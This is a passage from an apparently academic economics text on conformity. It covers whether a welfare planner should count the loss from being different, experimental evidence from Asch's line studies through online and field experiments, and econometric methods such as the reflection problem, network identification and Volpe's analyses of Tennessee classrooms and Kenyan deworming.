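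The other answer implies that a large part of the $59 value comes from not being the one who is left out, so the $59 alone would overstate how much better off TikTok made its users. Addiction alone wouldn't explain the difference between the two answers, because a student who only wanted help to stop would have accepted a small payment to leave alone. But the students may have been trapped by worry about missing the jokes, news and invitations that reached everyone else, rather than by a taste for conformity.

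Other researchers have measured how much worse off people are when they are compared with an average. Many energy companies send households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours'. Evaluators would normally subtract the cost of printing and postage from the value of the energy saved. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019), Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler also asked recipients how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to keep getting the reports.

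The reports still did more good than harm, but the usual method made the benefit look at least twice as large as it was. Households that cut their energy use spent time and money to do so or put up with colder rooms, and some may have disliked being told they compared badly. Most people were glad to have the reports, but a sizeable minority would rather not have received them, even for free. Allcott and Kessler calculate that sending them only to suitable households would more than double the gain.

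Both studies measure what a social situation is worth to people by asking them directly, which gives information that observing their choices cannot. But neither study separates the conformity loss from other things that change at the same time. A household that would pay to avoid a report on its energy use might feel ashamed of that use, or might just dislike unwanted mail.

### Should a planner count the conformity loss at all?

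Every calculation of the first best in this section counts the conformity loss along with everything else people care about. One could object that a planner should help people live as they would like to, and should not treat their unease about being different as a reason to make them more alike. Accepting this objection changes the advice completely, as the star of three friends shows.

| | Ada (minutes) | Ben and Cleo (minutes each) | Total private utility | Total utility |
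|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at her ideal | 120 | 60 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Equilibrium | 100 | 80 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| First best | 87 | 76 | 2.78 | 2.73 |

A planner who counts only private utility prefers the equilibrium to the first best and would like to move people further away from the first best. To get each person to their private ideal, this planner would subsidize Ada by 1 unit per hour and tax Ben and Cleo at the same rate. A planner who also counts the conformity loss would tax Ada and subsidize Ben and Cleo.

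The case for counting social distance in welfare is that people feel it. Someone who eats lunch alone because she keeps different hours is worse off in a way that matters to her, and a planner who ignored this would be replacing her judgement with someone else's. In the example, putting everyone at her ideal would reduce the three friends' total utility, as they themselves value it, by more than a third.

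It is harder to defend counting other people's discomfort at what a worker does. When workers mind their distance from each colleague, the planner puts twice as much weight on conformity as they do, and the extra weight comes entirely from how colleagues feel about each other's hours. Few people would object if a worker's hours made meetings hard to arrange. But under the same formula, a planner would also put pressure on someone whose religion or clothes annoy her neighbours, and the pressure would increase with their annoyance. A planner could reasonably count a worker's own unease at being different and ignore her colleagues' unease, which in a large office would mean leaving everyone's choices alone.

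It also matters why people lose by differing from the average. If they conform to win esteem at others' expense, the gains and losses cancel and the planner can ignore them, as in Morris and Shin's model. If they conform because colleagues punish them for differing, a planner might do better to stop the punishment than to help people avoid it. If they get help and company from people who live as they do, as in Akerlof's model of social classes, the loss from differing is as real as any other.

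These models also don't settle whether people would be better off with a weaker taste for conformity. If θ fell to zero, Ada, Ben and Cleo would have a total utility of 3, more than any tax could give them. But this result depends on treating conformity only as a loss. Ulph and Ulph instead describe a benefit from belonging to a group of like-minded people, which someone who stopped caring about conformity would presumably lose. The two descriptions can lead to the same choices but have opposite implications for whether to encourage people to care less.

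Both planners would recommend that everyone in the office stuck at eight hours move together to ten. They would all still be at the average, so their private utility would rise without any added conformity loss. Both planners would also recommend that Kim, Lee and Mia all meet at the higher position, where Kim and Lee would each have more private utility and more company. Getting a group out of a trap is therefore much easier to justify than adjusting how far apart people are in an ordinary equilibrium, where the gain is often small and its direction depends on whose discomfort counts.

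## What do experiments show about the pull of the group?

The models assume a conformity loss and derive how people would behave. Experimenters can look for that loss by comparing what people choose alone with what they choose after learning what others chose. The hard part is ruling out other reasons for following a group, especially the belief that its members know better.

### Following a group that is plainly wrong

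In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But in his experiment, each subject sat among other students who were secretly following instructions (Asch, 1955, *Opinions and Social Pressure*). Everyone answered aloud, with the subject near the end, and in 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer.

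Asch's 123 subjects, all male college students, gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the rounds in which the rest of the group answered wrongly. They were right in the other 63.2%, which textbooks tend to play down. The British Psychological Society described a review of 20 introductory textbooks, only one of which reported the larger figure.

In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 experiments of this kind, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people gave wrong answers 29% of the time, or 25% in experiments that followed Asch's procedure strictly. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group than on the individual.

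Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 students at the University of Bern and found that the effect persists, with wrong answers 33% of the time. They then asked the same students, in the same groups, five political questions. The rest of each group was randomly assigned to say yes or no.

| Should they have more power or freedom? | Subjects who said yes when the group said yes | Subjects who said yes when the group said no |
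|---|---|---|
| The federal government (power) | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions (power) | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association (power) | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens (freedom) | 81% | 33% |
| Companies (freedom) | 46% | 8% |

The average difference is 38 percentage points, so more than a third of the answers depended on what the group said. Franzen and Mader point out that the questions were mild and that the students may rarely have thought about them. People might resist the group more on subjects they care about.

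These results don't show why people followed the group. When Asch interviewed his subjects, some said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some said they had not wanted to spoil his results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves and tried to hide it. The first subjects relied on the majority's answers as information and the last wanted acceptance, but both gave the same answers.

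In his full account of the experiments, Asch describes a variation in which 14 subjects wrote their answers down while the others spoke aloud. Errors fell to 12.5%, which suggests that much of the effect depended on being heard. Even so, 13 of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's. Bond and Smith, by contrast, found no significant difference between experiments in which the group learned the subject's answer and those in which it did not. However, only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer from the group, and those 14 differed from the rest in other ways.

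### Will people pay to agree?

Paying subjects for correct answers can help separate the two motives. A subject who can see which line is right but dreads disagreeing with everyone then has a reason to speak up, while one who believes the group has a reason to follow it.

Franzen and Mader paid about half of their subjects one Swiss franc for each correct answer. In the six rounds where the group was wrong, unpaid subjects made 1.97 errors on average (33%) and paid subjects made 1.47 (25%). The payment therefore removed about a quarter of the conforming answers. The paid subjects, who also received 20 francs for taking part, still gave up an average of almost a franc and a half each.

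That is a small but real cost, though not everyone who bore it did so to fit in. Subjects who believed the group was right did not think they were giving up anything. The experiment also can't show how many subjects would have conformed if a correct answer had been worth 50 francs.

Earlier experiments on how payment affects conformity seem to contradict each other. Franzen and Mader describe one in which 90 people identified figures they had briefly seen, alongside two others who gave wrong answers. A chance to win $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In another, 391 people answered trivia questions online and could see the most popular answer. Higher rewards made them more likely to choose it.

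Franzen and Mader call the evidence inconclusive, but it fits the distinction between the motives fairly well. Payment makes people more independent when they can see the right answer for themselves, but gives them more reason to rely on the group when they can't, because the group may then be their best source of information.

### Experiments that leave nothing to learn

A cleaner test makes the group's choices useless as information. In *Conformity in the lab*, Goeree and Yariv (2015) asked people to guess an unknown fact for money. Before guessing, each participant chose to see either a private clue or the guesses of earlier participants who had seen no clue. Participants still chose the earlier guesses 34% of the time, and 88% of those who did so then copied them.

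Someone who gives up a clue that is right 70% of the time to copy uninformed people lowers her chance of being right to 50%. Some participants still did this when the stakes were five times higher. However, some may have failed to grasp that the earlier guesses contained no information, and their behaviour would look the same as that of people who enjoy agreeing with the group.

In *Preference Conformism*, an experiment published in 2018, Enrique Fatas, Shaun Hargreaves Heap and David Rojo Arjona tried to rule out other reasons why people behave alike. They found that people's preferences became more alike, though not everyone's did.

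Sun, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *U-Shaped Conformity in Online Social Networks*, ran a field experiment on a choice with no right answer, which removed the need to learn from others. They studied 13,301 users of Kaixin, a Chinese social network, who were decorating virtual houses. After a user chose one of six wall colours, half of the users saw a message that named a different colour as the most popular among their friends and gave the share of friends who had chosen it. The researchers generated the colour and the share at random, so the message could not reflect tastes that friends had in common. Each user could then repaint.

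Users were generally more likely to switch to a colour after learning it was popular. But they were most likely to switch when the stated share was near 50% or near 100%, and least likely when it was around 80%.

The models of yes-or-no choices don't predict this, because in them each extra friend who chooses a colour makes it more attractive. Sun and colleagues suggest that people want both to belong and to be distinctive. A colour that half of a user's friends have chosen lets her do both. If 80% have chosen it, it is less distinctive, and if all of them have, she would be the only one to refuse it.

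Sun and colleagues inferred these motives from the shape of the curve and had no direct evidence of what users were thinking. Little is at stake in repainting a virtual wall, so even a weak wish to be distinctive could influence that choice. The same wish might have no visible effect on a decision as serious as leaving school.

### What people do when they learn the average

In the standard model, people above the average lower their choices and people below it raise theirs. *An Experimental Investigation of Why Individuals Conform* (Zafar, 2009) tested for both changes by having participants divide money between themselves and the American Red Cross. No one's earnings depended on anyone else's choice, and the charity was so well known that participants would learn little about its quality from other people's gifts.

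Unusually generous people gave less once they learned the average gift in their group, even though their own gifts remained private. The least generous gave more when the others could see who had given what. (When people saw every gift instead of just the average, they moved towards the most common one.)

Both shifts fit a wish to be close to the average, but each also has another explanation. A generous person who learns that others give less may feel entitled to keep more. Someone who has given little may give more to look kind rather than average. But the wish to look kind can't explain everything, because participants gave less in front of people they knew.

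Wesley Schultz and his colleagues reported a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 2007. They left notes at 290 households in San Marcos, California, comparing each household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than the average cut their use by about 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, while those that had used less increased theirs by about 0.9.

Some of this would have happened anyway, because a household that used little electricity in one fortnight may just have been away, and its use would rise when it returned. Schultz and his colleagues also added a hand-drawn face to some of the notes, smiling for households below the average and frowning for those above it. Low users who received a smiling face were just as likely to have been away, but they did not significantly increase their use.

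A model based on distance alone cannot easily explain the effect of the smiling face. The face signalled approval of low electricity use but left the household exactly as far from the average as before. If people simply disliked being different, it should have had no effect. It seems more likely that households took the average as a guide to how much use was acceptable, and that the face gave them a better guide.

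Hunt Allcott's 2011 study, *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, tested energy reports like those in the last section in randomized trials with about 600,000 American households. Households that received the reports cut their electricity use by 2% on average. The reduction was 6.3% among the tenth of households that had used the most electricity and 0.3% among the tenth that had used the least.

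A pull towards the average would have made the lowest users consume more. But the reports also gave tips for saving energy, praised low users and showed how little the most efficient neighbours used, so they did not test that pull alone. It is also unclear from Allcott's study whether the praise kept the lowest users from consuming more. He compared households just on either side of the line between two ratings and found that the rating had no significant effect on how much they saved.

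### Is it the distance from the average that matters?

Asch's experiments offer a different test, because he varied the number of people who disagreed with the subject.

| Number of opponents | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

The influence of opponents grew quickly up to three opponents and then hardly changed. Two simple models fail to predict this. If people cared only about their distance from the average, one opponent would have as much influence as fifteen, since the average is the same. If they added up their distance from each person, every extra opponent would increase the pressure.

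Learning could explain both parts of this pattern. One person may be mistaken, but three people who agree are harder to dismiss. Further agreement adds little if the others seem to be copying each other, and many of Asch's subjects suspected that the group was following whoever spoke first.

The effect of a single dissenter is harder to explain by distance. When one other person gave correct answers, subjects' errors fell by three quarters. Suppose the right line is 3 inches long and a subject faces eight people who all choose one of 4¼ inches. If one of the eight switches to the right line, the group's average falls only to about 4.1 inches. Under a quadratic loss, this reduces the subject's penalty for telling the truth by less than a quarter.

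Asch also tried a dissenter whose answers were even further from the truth than the majority's, and errors dropped to 9%. A model based on the group's average would predict slightly more errors, because this dissenter moved the average away from the correct answer. Subjects seem to have cared less about how far they were from the others than about being the only one who disagreed.

How closely other people agree also matters when answers lie on a continuous scale, as working hours do. In *When Others Agree More Closely* (2026), participants estimated where a target had briefly appeared, saw two partners' estimates and then revised their own. They shifted their estimates further towards their partners' when the partners' estimates were close together.

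In the quadratic model, only the partners' average affects what a person chooses, so estimates of 58 and 62 should have the same influence as 50 and 70. But a person trying to learn has good reason to treat the two pairs differently. Suppose her own estimate is 50, with a typical error of 5, and she judges her partners' accuracy only by how closely they agree with each other. She should give their average a weight of about 86% in the first case, which would take her to 58.6, and 20% in the second, which would take her to 52.

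The paper explains the result roughly as learning from evidence. The effect was weaker when participants believed the estimates came from computer programs, which the paper takes as a sign that people judge the source as well as the numbers. Judging the source could be sensible, since two programs may agree only because they share a flaw.

Close agreement might also strengthen the wish to fit in. Zafar's model divides a person's distance from the group's choice by the standard deviation of the others' choices, so giving $2 less than the average is more uncomfortable when everyone else has given nearly the same amount. The experiment with targets cannot separate the wish to fit in from learning, because participants had a reason to want their partners' information.

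### Absolute, quadratic or neither

A quadratic conformity loss encourages compromise, and some of Asch's rounds made compromise possible. In one round, the right line was 3 inches long, the group chose a 4¼-inch line, and the third line was 3¾ inches. If the discomfort of giving a wrong answer and the conformity loss both grow with the square of the distance, anyone with a taste for conformity θ between about 0.4 and 4 should choose the middle line.

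In the rounds where the group chose the worst line, 81% of subjects' errors matched the group's answer exactly, and only 19% were compromises between that answer and the correct one. Asch found the same pattern when subjects compared the brightness of two discs. When the group called the darker disc brighter, subjects could have compromised by calling the discs equal, but they did so in only 5 of 51 errors.

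This pattern suggests that at least one of the two losses is concave, so that the first step away from the truth, or from the group, causes most of the discomfort. The loss from leaving the truth is a good candidate. A slightly wrong answer to a factual question is still wrong, and it doesn't satisfy the group either. Working an hour less than one would like isn't a factual error, so people may compromise more over their hours than over their judgment of a line's length.

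When subjects wrote their answers down, the pattern reversed, and all ten of their errors in these rounds were compromises. People who were unsure of what they saw and gave some weight to the group's judgement would answer this way, but 14 subjects are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The absolute and quadratic losses also lead to different predictions about whether groups that start apart stay apart. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) studied 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages who played a public-goods game. In this game, each person decides how much of her money to contribute to a shared benefit, although she would earn more by letting the others pay. Each anonymous group of five played ten rounds. Players received up to 12 lempiras per round and earned a total of several days' income.

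Contributions soon split into a high path and a low path, which rarely converged. When about 60% of players contributed more than the average in the first few rounds, contributions were very likely to finish high. Contributions fell from the high path more often than they rose from the low one.

Players also responded almost one-for-one to what the rest of their group had contributed in the previous round. The quadratic model can produce this only if players have an almost unlimited taste for conformity. With a weaker taste, the contributions of groups with the same ideals would converge. Even if players moved nine tenths of the way from their ideal to the previous average, a gap of 4 lempiras between two groups would shrink to about 1.5 by the tenth round.

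Under Akerlof's absolute loss, groups could stay at many different levels, but the Honduran players settled on two. The 60% threshold looks more like the tipping point in the model of yes-or-no choices. Perhaps villagers first decided whether to be someone who contributes, and then how much to give.

There are two reasons not to treat the Honduran result as a measure of the taste for conformity. First, the estimate relies partly on contributions in still earlier rounds, so it would be wrong if those rounds also affected players directly. Second, players may have contributed because they thought it fair to repay other people's generosity. Zafar suggests that the two motives can be told apart when the cause is useless, because a conformist would still give if others did, while someone who wanted to return a favour would have none to return. In Honduras, each player's contribution benefited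 the rest of her group, so either motive could have kept contributions high.

### How much people differ

An average error rate of 37% could mean that each of Asch's subjects conformed about a third of the time. The table compares his results with those expected if every subject had the same chance of error in every round.

| Wrong answers out of 12 | Asch's subjects | Expected if everyone were alike |
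|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 35 | 36 |
| 4 to 7 | 24 | 82 |
| 8 to 12 | 35 | 4 |

Most of Asch's subjects tended strongly either to resist the group or to yield to it. Six of them gave a wrong answer every time. When Asch extended the experiment to 36 rounds in which the group was wrong, subjects mostly kept resisting or yielding as they had at the start.

A model in which everyone has the same θ would therefore describe few of these people well. Differences in θ also affect how a group behaves. If some people in an office ignore their colleagues and others copy them, those who ignore their colleagues largely determine where the average settles, and those who copy make it look as though everyone preferred that average.

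Researchers have had limited success in predicting who will conform. Bond and Smith found somewhat more conformity among women than among men. Franzen and Mader tested intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and found a clear relationship only for openness to experience, with more open people following the group less often. On Kaixin, men, older people, newer users, users with fewer friends and people from poorer towns were more likely to adopt the popular colour.

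People also differ in how much they want to know what others think. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) let participants choose between a private clue and other people's past guesses, and varied which was more useful. Some participants relied too much on other people, and about as many relied too much on their own clue. These errors largely cancelled out, so the group's average behaviour looked sensible even though many participants chose poorly.

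Some people deliberately do the opposite of the group, but in an ordinary experiment they can look like people who ignore it. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2024), in *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward*, found a way to distinguish the two. Suppose someone who knows nothing of others' opinions prefers painting A to painting B, and B to painting C. She should then prefer A to C. If she picks C over A after learning what others like, she is conforming if they like C and trying to be different if they like A.

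They used this method for questions of fact, matters of taste and a creative task, in situations where someone would single out one person for reward or punishment. People conformed more when they expected the person singled out to be punished, and less when they expected a reward. An employee might therefore keep the same hours as everyone else when she fears layoffs and different hours when she hopes for a promotion, even though she minds being different just as much in both cases.

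## Can conformity be measured from everyday behaviour?

Experimenters can control what people learn about each other. In everyday life, friends usually behave alike, but this is weak evidence of conformity. They may have been similar before they met, as with the two friends who smoke. They may also share surroundings, such as a strict school that makes them all study for two hours each evening.

Influence can also take different forms. Ada may study longer because her friend Ben does, as we would expect if she has a taste for conformity. Or she may study longer because Ben's well-educated parents help her with her homework, even if Ben studies little. Economists call the influence of Ben's behaviour an endogenous effect and the influence of his background a contextual effect.

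The econometrician Charles Manski compares the researcher to someone watching a person and their mirror image move together. However long they watch, an observer who knows no optics can't tell from the movements alone whether the image follows the person, the person follows the image, or both respond to something else.

### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, gave the name "reflection problem" to the difficulty of learning from a group's average behaviour whether that average influences its members. The standard equation for such studies, known as the linear-in-means model, is

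y = α + βȳ + γx + δx̄ + ε

Let y be the minutes a student studies each evening and x her parents' years of schooling. Their averages in her class are ȳ and x̄, and ε is everything else that affects her study time. The endogenous effect is β, which equals the λ of the earlier sections if conformity is its only cause. The contextual effect is δ.

Suppose the researcher has already ruled out selection and shared surroundings, so that ε is unrelated to the parents' schooling. Taking the average of both sides over a large class gives

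ȳ = α + βȳ + (γ + δ)x̄

and therefore

ȳ = [α + (γ + δ)x̄] / (1 − β)

Two classes with the same average schooling among parents will then have the same average study time. The researcher never sees one of these averages change without the other, so she can't tell which of them matters. Replacing ȳ in the first equation shows what she can learn:

y = α/(1 − β) + γx + [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)]x̄

A researcher can estimate three numbers from the data, but there are four unknowns. Suppose she finds that a student studies four minutes longer for each extra year of schooling the student's own parents have, and another four minutes for each extra year in the class average of parents' schooling. At least three different explanations fit these results equally well.

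| Endogenous effect β | Contextual effect δ | Effect of one more year in the class average (minutes) | Effect of a study programme on classmates who don't join it (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The programme in the last column enrols half the class and would make each participant study 20 minutes longer even if her classmates changed nothing. A school could not learn from this data whether the benefits would spread.

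The researcher can infer even less if she doesn't know whom students compare themselves with. Manski (1991), in an earlier version of *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, gives an example in which she knows each student's ability and ethnicity. If she assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will be consistent with students matching their group and ability having no direct effect. If she assumes instead that the comparison group is everyone of the same ethnicity, the same data will be consistent with students having no influence on one another.

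### Choosing people's companions at random

Some colleges assign roommates at random, which prevents studious people from choosing each other. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2019), in *Peer Effects in Networks*, point out that the results are still easy to misread. If students randomly assigned a roommate who smokes earn lower grades, then living with a smoker has lowered their grades. But smoking itself may not be the reason, because smokers may also drink more or study less, and random assignment doesn't separate a roommate's smoking from her other habits and abilities.

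In a well-known attempt to use such evidence, Carrell, Sacerdote and West studied squadrons of first-year students at the US Air Force Academy and designed new ones that they expected to raise the grades of the weakest students. Those students did worse instead. Ushchev and Zenou attribute the failure to ignoring who was connected to whom within a squadron, while Bramoullé and colleagues think it shows the danger of predicting the effects of new groups without knowing why people influence each other.

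### Friends of friends

The reflection problem arises because everyone in a class has the same reference group. *Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) shows that the problem usually disappears when each person has their own reference group.

Suppose that Ada follows Ben, Ben follows Cleo, and Cleo follows nobody. Ada doesn't know Cleo. If Cleo's parents had one more year of schooling, Cleo would study four minutes longer. The table shows what would happen to Ada and Ben under the same three explanations.

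| Endogenous effect β | Contextual effect δ | Change for Ben (minutes) | Change for Ada (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Cleo's parents can affect Ada only by changing how long Ben studies, so dividing Ada's change by Ben's gives β in every row. Cleo's background is an instrument for Ben's behaviour, like the cigarettes in Ben's house in the smoking example. This doesn't work in a closed group, because everyone who influences Ben also influences Ada directly.

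Conformity is harder to measure when people share surroundings that the researcher can't observe. If a school has excellent clubs that she doesn't know about, she can only compare its students with each other, which leaves her with less information from the network. The star in which Ben and Cleo are both friends with Ada is then no longer enough to measure conformity, but a chain of four friends is, as is any other network in which two people are at least three steps apart.

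Lee discovered in 2007 that conformity can also be measured by comparing groups of different sizes. If two students are each other's only companions and β is 0.5, an extra year of schooling for one student's parents adds 5.3 minutes to her study time instead of 4, because when she studies more, the other student does too, which raises her own study time further. In a class of 20 it adds only 4.1 minutes, because she has little influence on the average. If β were zero, it would add 4 minutes in both cases. This method assumes that group size doesn't change how strongly students influence each other, which is doubtful if small classes are friendlier.

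The friends-of-friends method depends on knowing who is friends with whom. If a survey misses a friendship between Ada and Cleo, Cleo's parents may affect Ada directly, which would make the estimate wrong. The estimate will also be wrong if popular students befriend each other and join more clubs for reasons the researcher can't see.

Combining networks with random assignment removes much of this second problem. Students at Bocconi University in Milan first took nine compulsory courses in randomly assigned classes. De Giorgi, Pellizzari and Redaelli looked at seven of these courses, counted two students as companions if they had shared a class in at least four, and used the resulting network to study how students chose their subjects. Two students may each have shared classes with a third but not with each other, so random assignment also determined which students were companions of companions.

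### Can these methods find influence where there is none?

In an influential 2014 overview, the economist Joshua Angrist argued that much of the evidence for peer effects may be an illusion. Bramoullé and colleagues reply to his criticism of their method. That criticism rests on an example in which γβ + δ is exactly zero.

If β is 0.5, γ is 4 and δ is −2, an extra year of schooling for Ben's parents makes Ben study four minutes longer. Ben's example makes Ada study two minutes longer, but his parents' schooling also directly makes her study two minutes less, so her study time doesn't change. The data look the same as in a world where nobody influences anybody but friends have something unobserved in common. Angrist therefore warned that the equation can seem to show influence in "a world otherwise characterized by social indifference".

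Bramoullé and his co-authors answer that their 2009 paper had already excluded this case, and that it requires an unlikely coincidence. The case can't arise if β is positive and the parents' schooling affects their own child and her friends in the same direction.

This is correct, but the exception is more likely than it sounds, because γβ + δ is also zero when friends have no influence at all (β = δ = 0). Cleo's background then does not predict Ben's behaviour, and an estimate of β based on it is useless. The method is therefore a poor test of whether friends have any influence, though it can measure influence that exists. Researchers should at least check that the backgrounds of friends' friends predict what friends do.

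Bramoullé and colleagues accept another of Angrist's objections, about measurement error. Suppose that students report their parents' schooling with errors, and that parents in the same neighbourhood have similar levels of schooling. Averaging over a class removes most of the errors, so the class average helps to predict the true schooling of a student's own parents. If errors make up half of the variation within each class, a true effect of four minutes per year of parental schooling will look like two minutes from the student's own parents and two from her classmates' parents, even though the classmates have no influence. Bramoullé and colleagues think this may be a major problem in many studies.

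### Conformity or some other benefit

Even a perfect estimate of β doesn't show that people dislike being different. Ada may study longer when Ben does because he can then explain things to her, which makes her work more productive. If the benefit depends on her friends' average study time, her best reply has the same form as a conformist's.

The two motives can have different effects when incentives change. Suppose β is 0.5 and a prize for good grades would make a student without friends study 20 minutes longer.

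| Motive | Student without friends | Student with friends, if only she can win the prize | Students with friends, if everyone can win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| More productive study | 20 | 20 | 40 |

(The middle column assumes that her friends don't change their study time.)

Under either motive, a student with friends responds twice as strongly when everyone can win the prize. So a researcher who studied only students with friends, and didn't know how much the prize was worth to them, could not tell the motives apart. Vincent Boucher and Bernard Fortin warned in 2016 that researchers who find a positive β often assume that social influence will multiply the effect of an incentive offered to everyone. That assumption is true only if friends make study more productive, as the table shows.

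Students without friends could settle the question because they have nobody to match. If they respond more strongly to the prize than students who can win it but whose friends cannot, conformity is the better explanation.

Such students are hard to find. In one study that used Add Health, a large American survey of adolescents, 23% of the students appeared to have no friends, but Bramoullé and colleagues point out that some of them probably had friends whom the survey missed. Students who really have no friends may differ from other students in many ways. They may also compare themselves with the whole school, in which case they still have a conformity loss.

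Network data can make it easier to tell whether people respond to the sum or the average of their friends' choices, because some people have many friends and others few. But a response to the average is compatible with both motives in the table.

### How strong is the taste for conformity?

If conformity is the only reason people follow their friends, β is the weight on the group and the taste for conformity θ is β/(1 − β). The worker in the first example, whose ideal is ten hours while her colleagues average six, helps show what some of the earlier estimates would mean.

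| Evidence | Implied taste for conformity θ | Hours she would work |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours of Dutch men | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| American students' smoking and drinking, simplest model | About 0.5 | About 8.7 |
| The same students, allowing for habits and foresight | More than 2 | Less than 7.3 |

(The last row leaves out the pull of her own past hours.)

The Dutch figure is probably too high as a measure of conformity, since those men seemed to care more about status. The other two rows come from the same students, so the difference between them shows that the estimate depends heavily on what else the researcher includes in the model. An estimate from one activity is also a poor guide to conformity in another.

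Economists have also fitted conformity models to juvenile crime and school activities. Patacchini and Zenou (2012) used one to study young offenders, and Boucher (2016) combined one with a model of how students choose their friends. In the Add Health data, Bramoullé and colleagues found that students took part in more artistic, sporting and social activities when their friends did. The researchers don't claim that this is all conformity, since students may enjoy these activities more with friends.

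### When people follow some of their companions and avoid others

All these estimates assume that a student gives each of her companions the same weight. Volpe instead divides people into types, such as boys and girls, and lets each type respond differently to each of the others. These influences form a table, or matrix, in which the entry J_bg is the influence of girls' average choice on boys. It need not equal J_gb, the influence of boys on girls, and it is negative if boys want to differ from girls.

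Negative influences can leave a group unable to reach a stable set of choices, as with the conformist and the rebel choosing between two hats. They can also produce equilibria that divide people's interests. Volpe gives the example of two groups who would both benefit from a medical treatment, such as a vaccine, but each want to differ from the other.

Suppose that 55% of each group would accept the vaccine if the groups ignored each other. If the wish to differ has a strength of 1.5 on the scale of the earlier yes-or-no model, there are two stable equilibria, each with 94% of one group and 8% of the other accepting the vaccine. Each group is better off on average in the equilibrium where most of its members accept, so neither equilibrium is best for both groups. A campaign that persuades more of one group will put off some of the other. By contrast, when all influences are positive and every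 type leans towards the same choice, one equilibrium is best for every type.

To measure these influences, Volpe compares different types of people in the same place. If m_b and m_g are the shares of boys and girls in a class who are expected to do well in an exam, the model says

log-odds for boys = h_b + c + J_bb·m_b + J_bg·m_g

log-odds for girls = h_g + c + J_gb·m_b + J_gg·m_g

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of doing well divided by the chance of not doing so. The terms h_b and h_g are what boys and girls bring with them, and c is everything the class shares, such as a good teacher. Subtracting the second line from the first removes c:

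difference = (h_b − h_g) + (J_bb − J_gb)·m_b − (J_gg − J_bg)·m_g

The researcher can therefore ignore the teacher's quality, but she learns only the differences between influences. A positive J_bb − J_gb could mean that boys follow other boys while girls ignore boys, or that boys ignore other boys while girls try to differ from boys.

The reflection problem doesn't arise in the same way here, because a share must lie between zero and one, so the average choice is a curved function of people's circumstances instead of a straight line. But the researcher has to know or estimate the shape of the curve, and Volpe assumes it is logistic in both applications below.

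### Two halves of the same class

The model also assumes that students respond to how well they expect their classmates to do, which researchers cannot observe. The actual results of a small class are a poor substitute because they partly reflect luck. When a class is lucky, its students' results and the class average are both high, so chance alone can look like influence. In one of Volpe's examples, a standard regression gives an estimate five times the true influence in groups of 100 and double the true influence in groups of 500.

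Volpe's solution is to divide each class into two parts at random and use the average in one part as an instrument for the average in the other. Luck in one part is unrelated to luck in the other, so anything the two averages share must come from the underlying expectation. In simulations with enough groups, the estimates were close to the true values, while the errors of the standard regression remained. The method assumes that students respond to expectations, not to what particular classmates actually do. If two friends in different parts of the class copy each other, luck in one part is no longer unrelated to luck in the other.

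### Tennessee classrooms

Volpe applies the method to Project STAR, an experiment that began in 1985 and randomly assigned children at 79 Tennessee schools to kindergarten classes. The outcome is whether a child scored in the top half of the state. For mathematics, the estimates of J_bb − J_gb and J_gg − J_bg are both 4.8, after allowing for differences between schools. For reading, they are 5.0 and 4.7.

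A value of 4.8 means that if the share of boys expected to do well rose by ten percentage points and the girls' chances stayed the same, a boy with a 50% chance of doing well would then have a chance of about 62%. Volpe concludes that children conform more to classmates of their own gender, so a programme that helps boys would mostly benefit other boys.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that whatever a class shares affects boys and girls equally. Suppose instead that no child influences another, but some teachers get slightly better results from boys and others from girls. When about half the children do well, each percentage point in a success rate corresponds to about 0.04 in the log-odds. The method would then produce differences of about 4, however small the teachers' bias. (This calculation is not in Volpe's paper.) Volpe's actual estimates are not much larger. Volpe found no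 sign that they varied with the teacher's experience or education, or with the poverty of the class, but teachers may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

### Deworming in Kenya

The other application concerns schools in Busia, Kenya, that offered children free treatment for intestinal worms. In 1998 and 1999, about three quarters of nearly 15,000 eligible students took it in a given year. Volpe distinguishes girls up to 13, boys up to 13 and older boys. (Older girls were not eligible.)

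The clearest differences are between the younger girls and the younger boys. In the simplest version, younger girls' influence on each other is 8.3 higher than their influence on younger boys, and younger boys' influence on each other is 9.4 higher than their influence on younger girls. Both figures are larger when Volpe allows for differences between years, students and schools. Comparisons with older boys mostly point the same way, but several are too imprecise to be sure of.

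Treating a child also protects classmates, so a child might skip treatment when many others have taken it. Volpe argues that if this were the only motive, all classmates would influence a child equally, or in proportion to how much infection they spread, and that imitation of similar children fits the results better. But children may also have learned about the treatment mainly from others like themselves. And if nurses in some schools were better at persuading girls and in others at persuading boys, the estimates would again show influence among girls and among boys even if there was none.

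## Is the true average what people follow?

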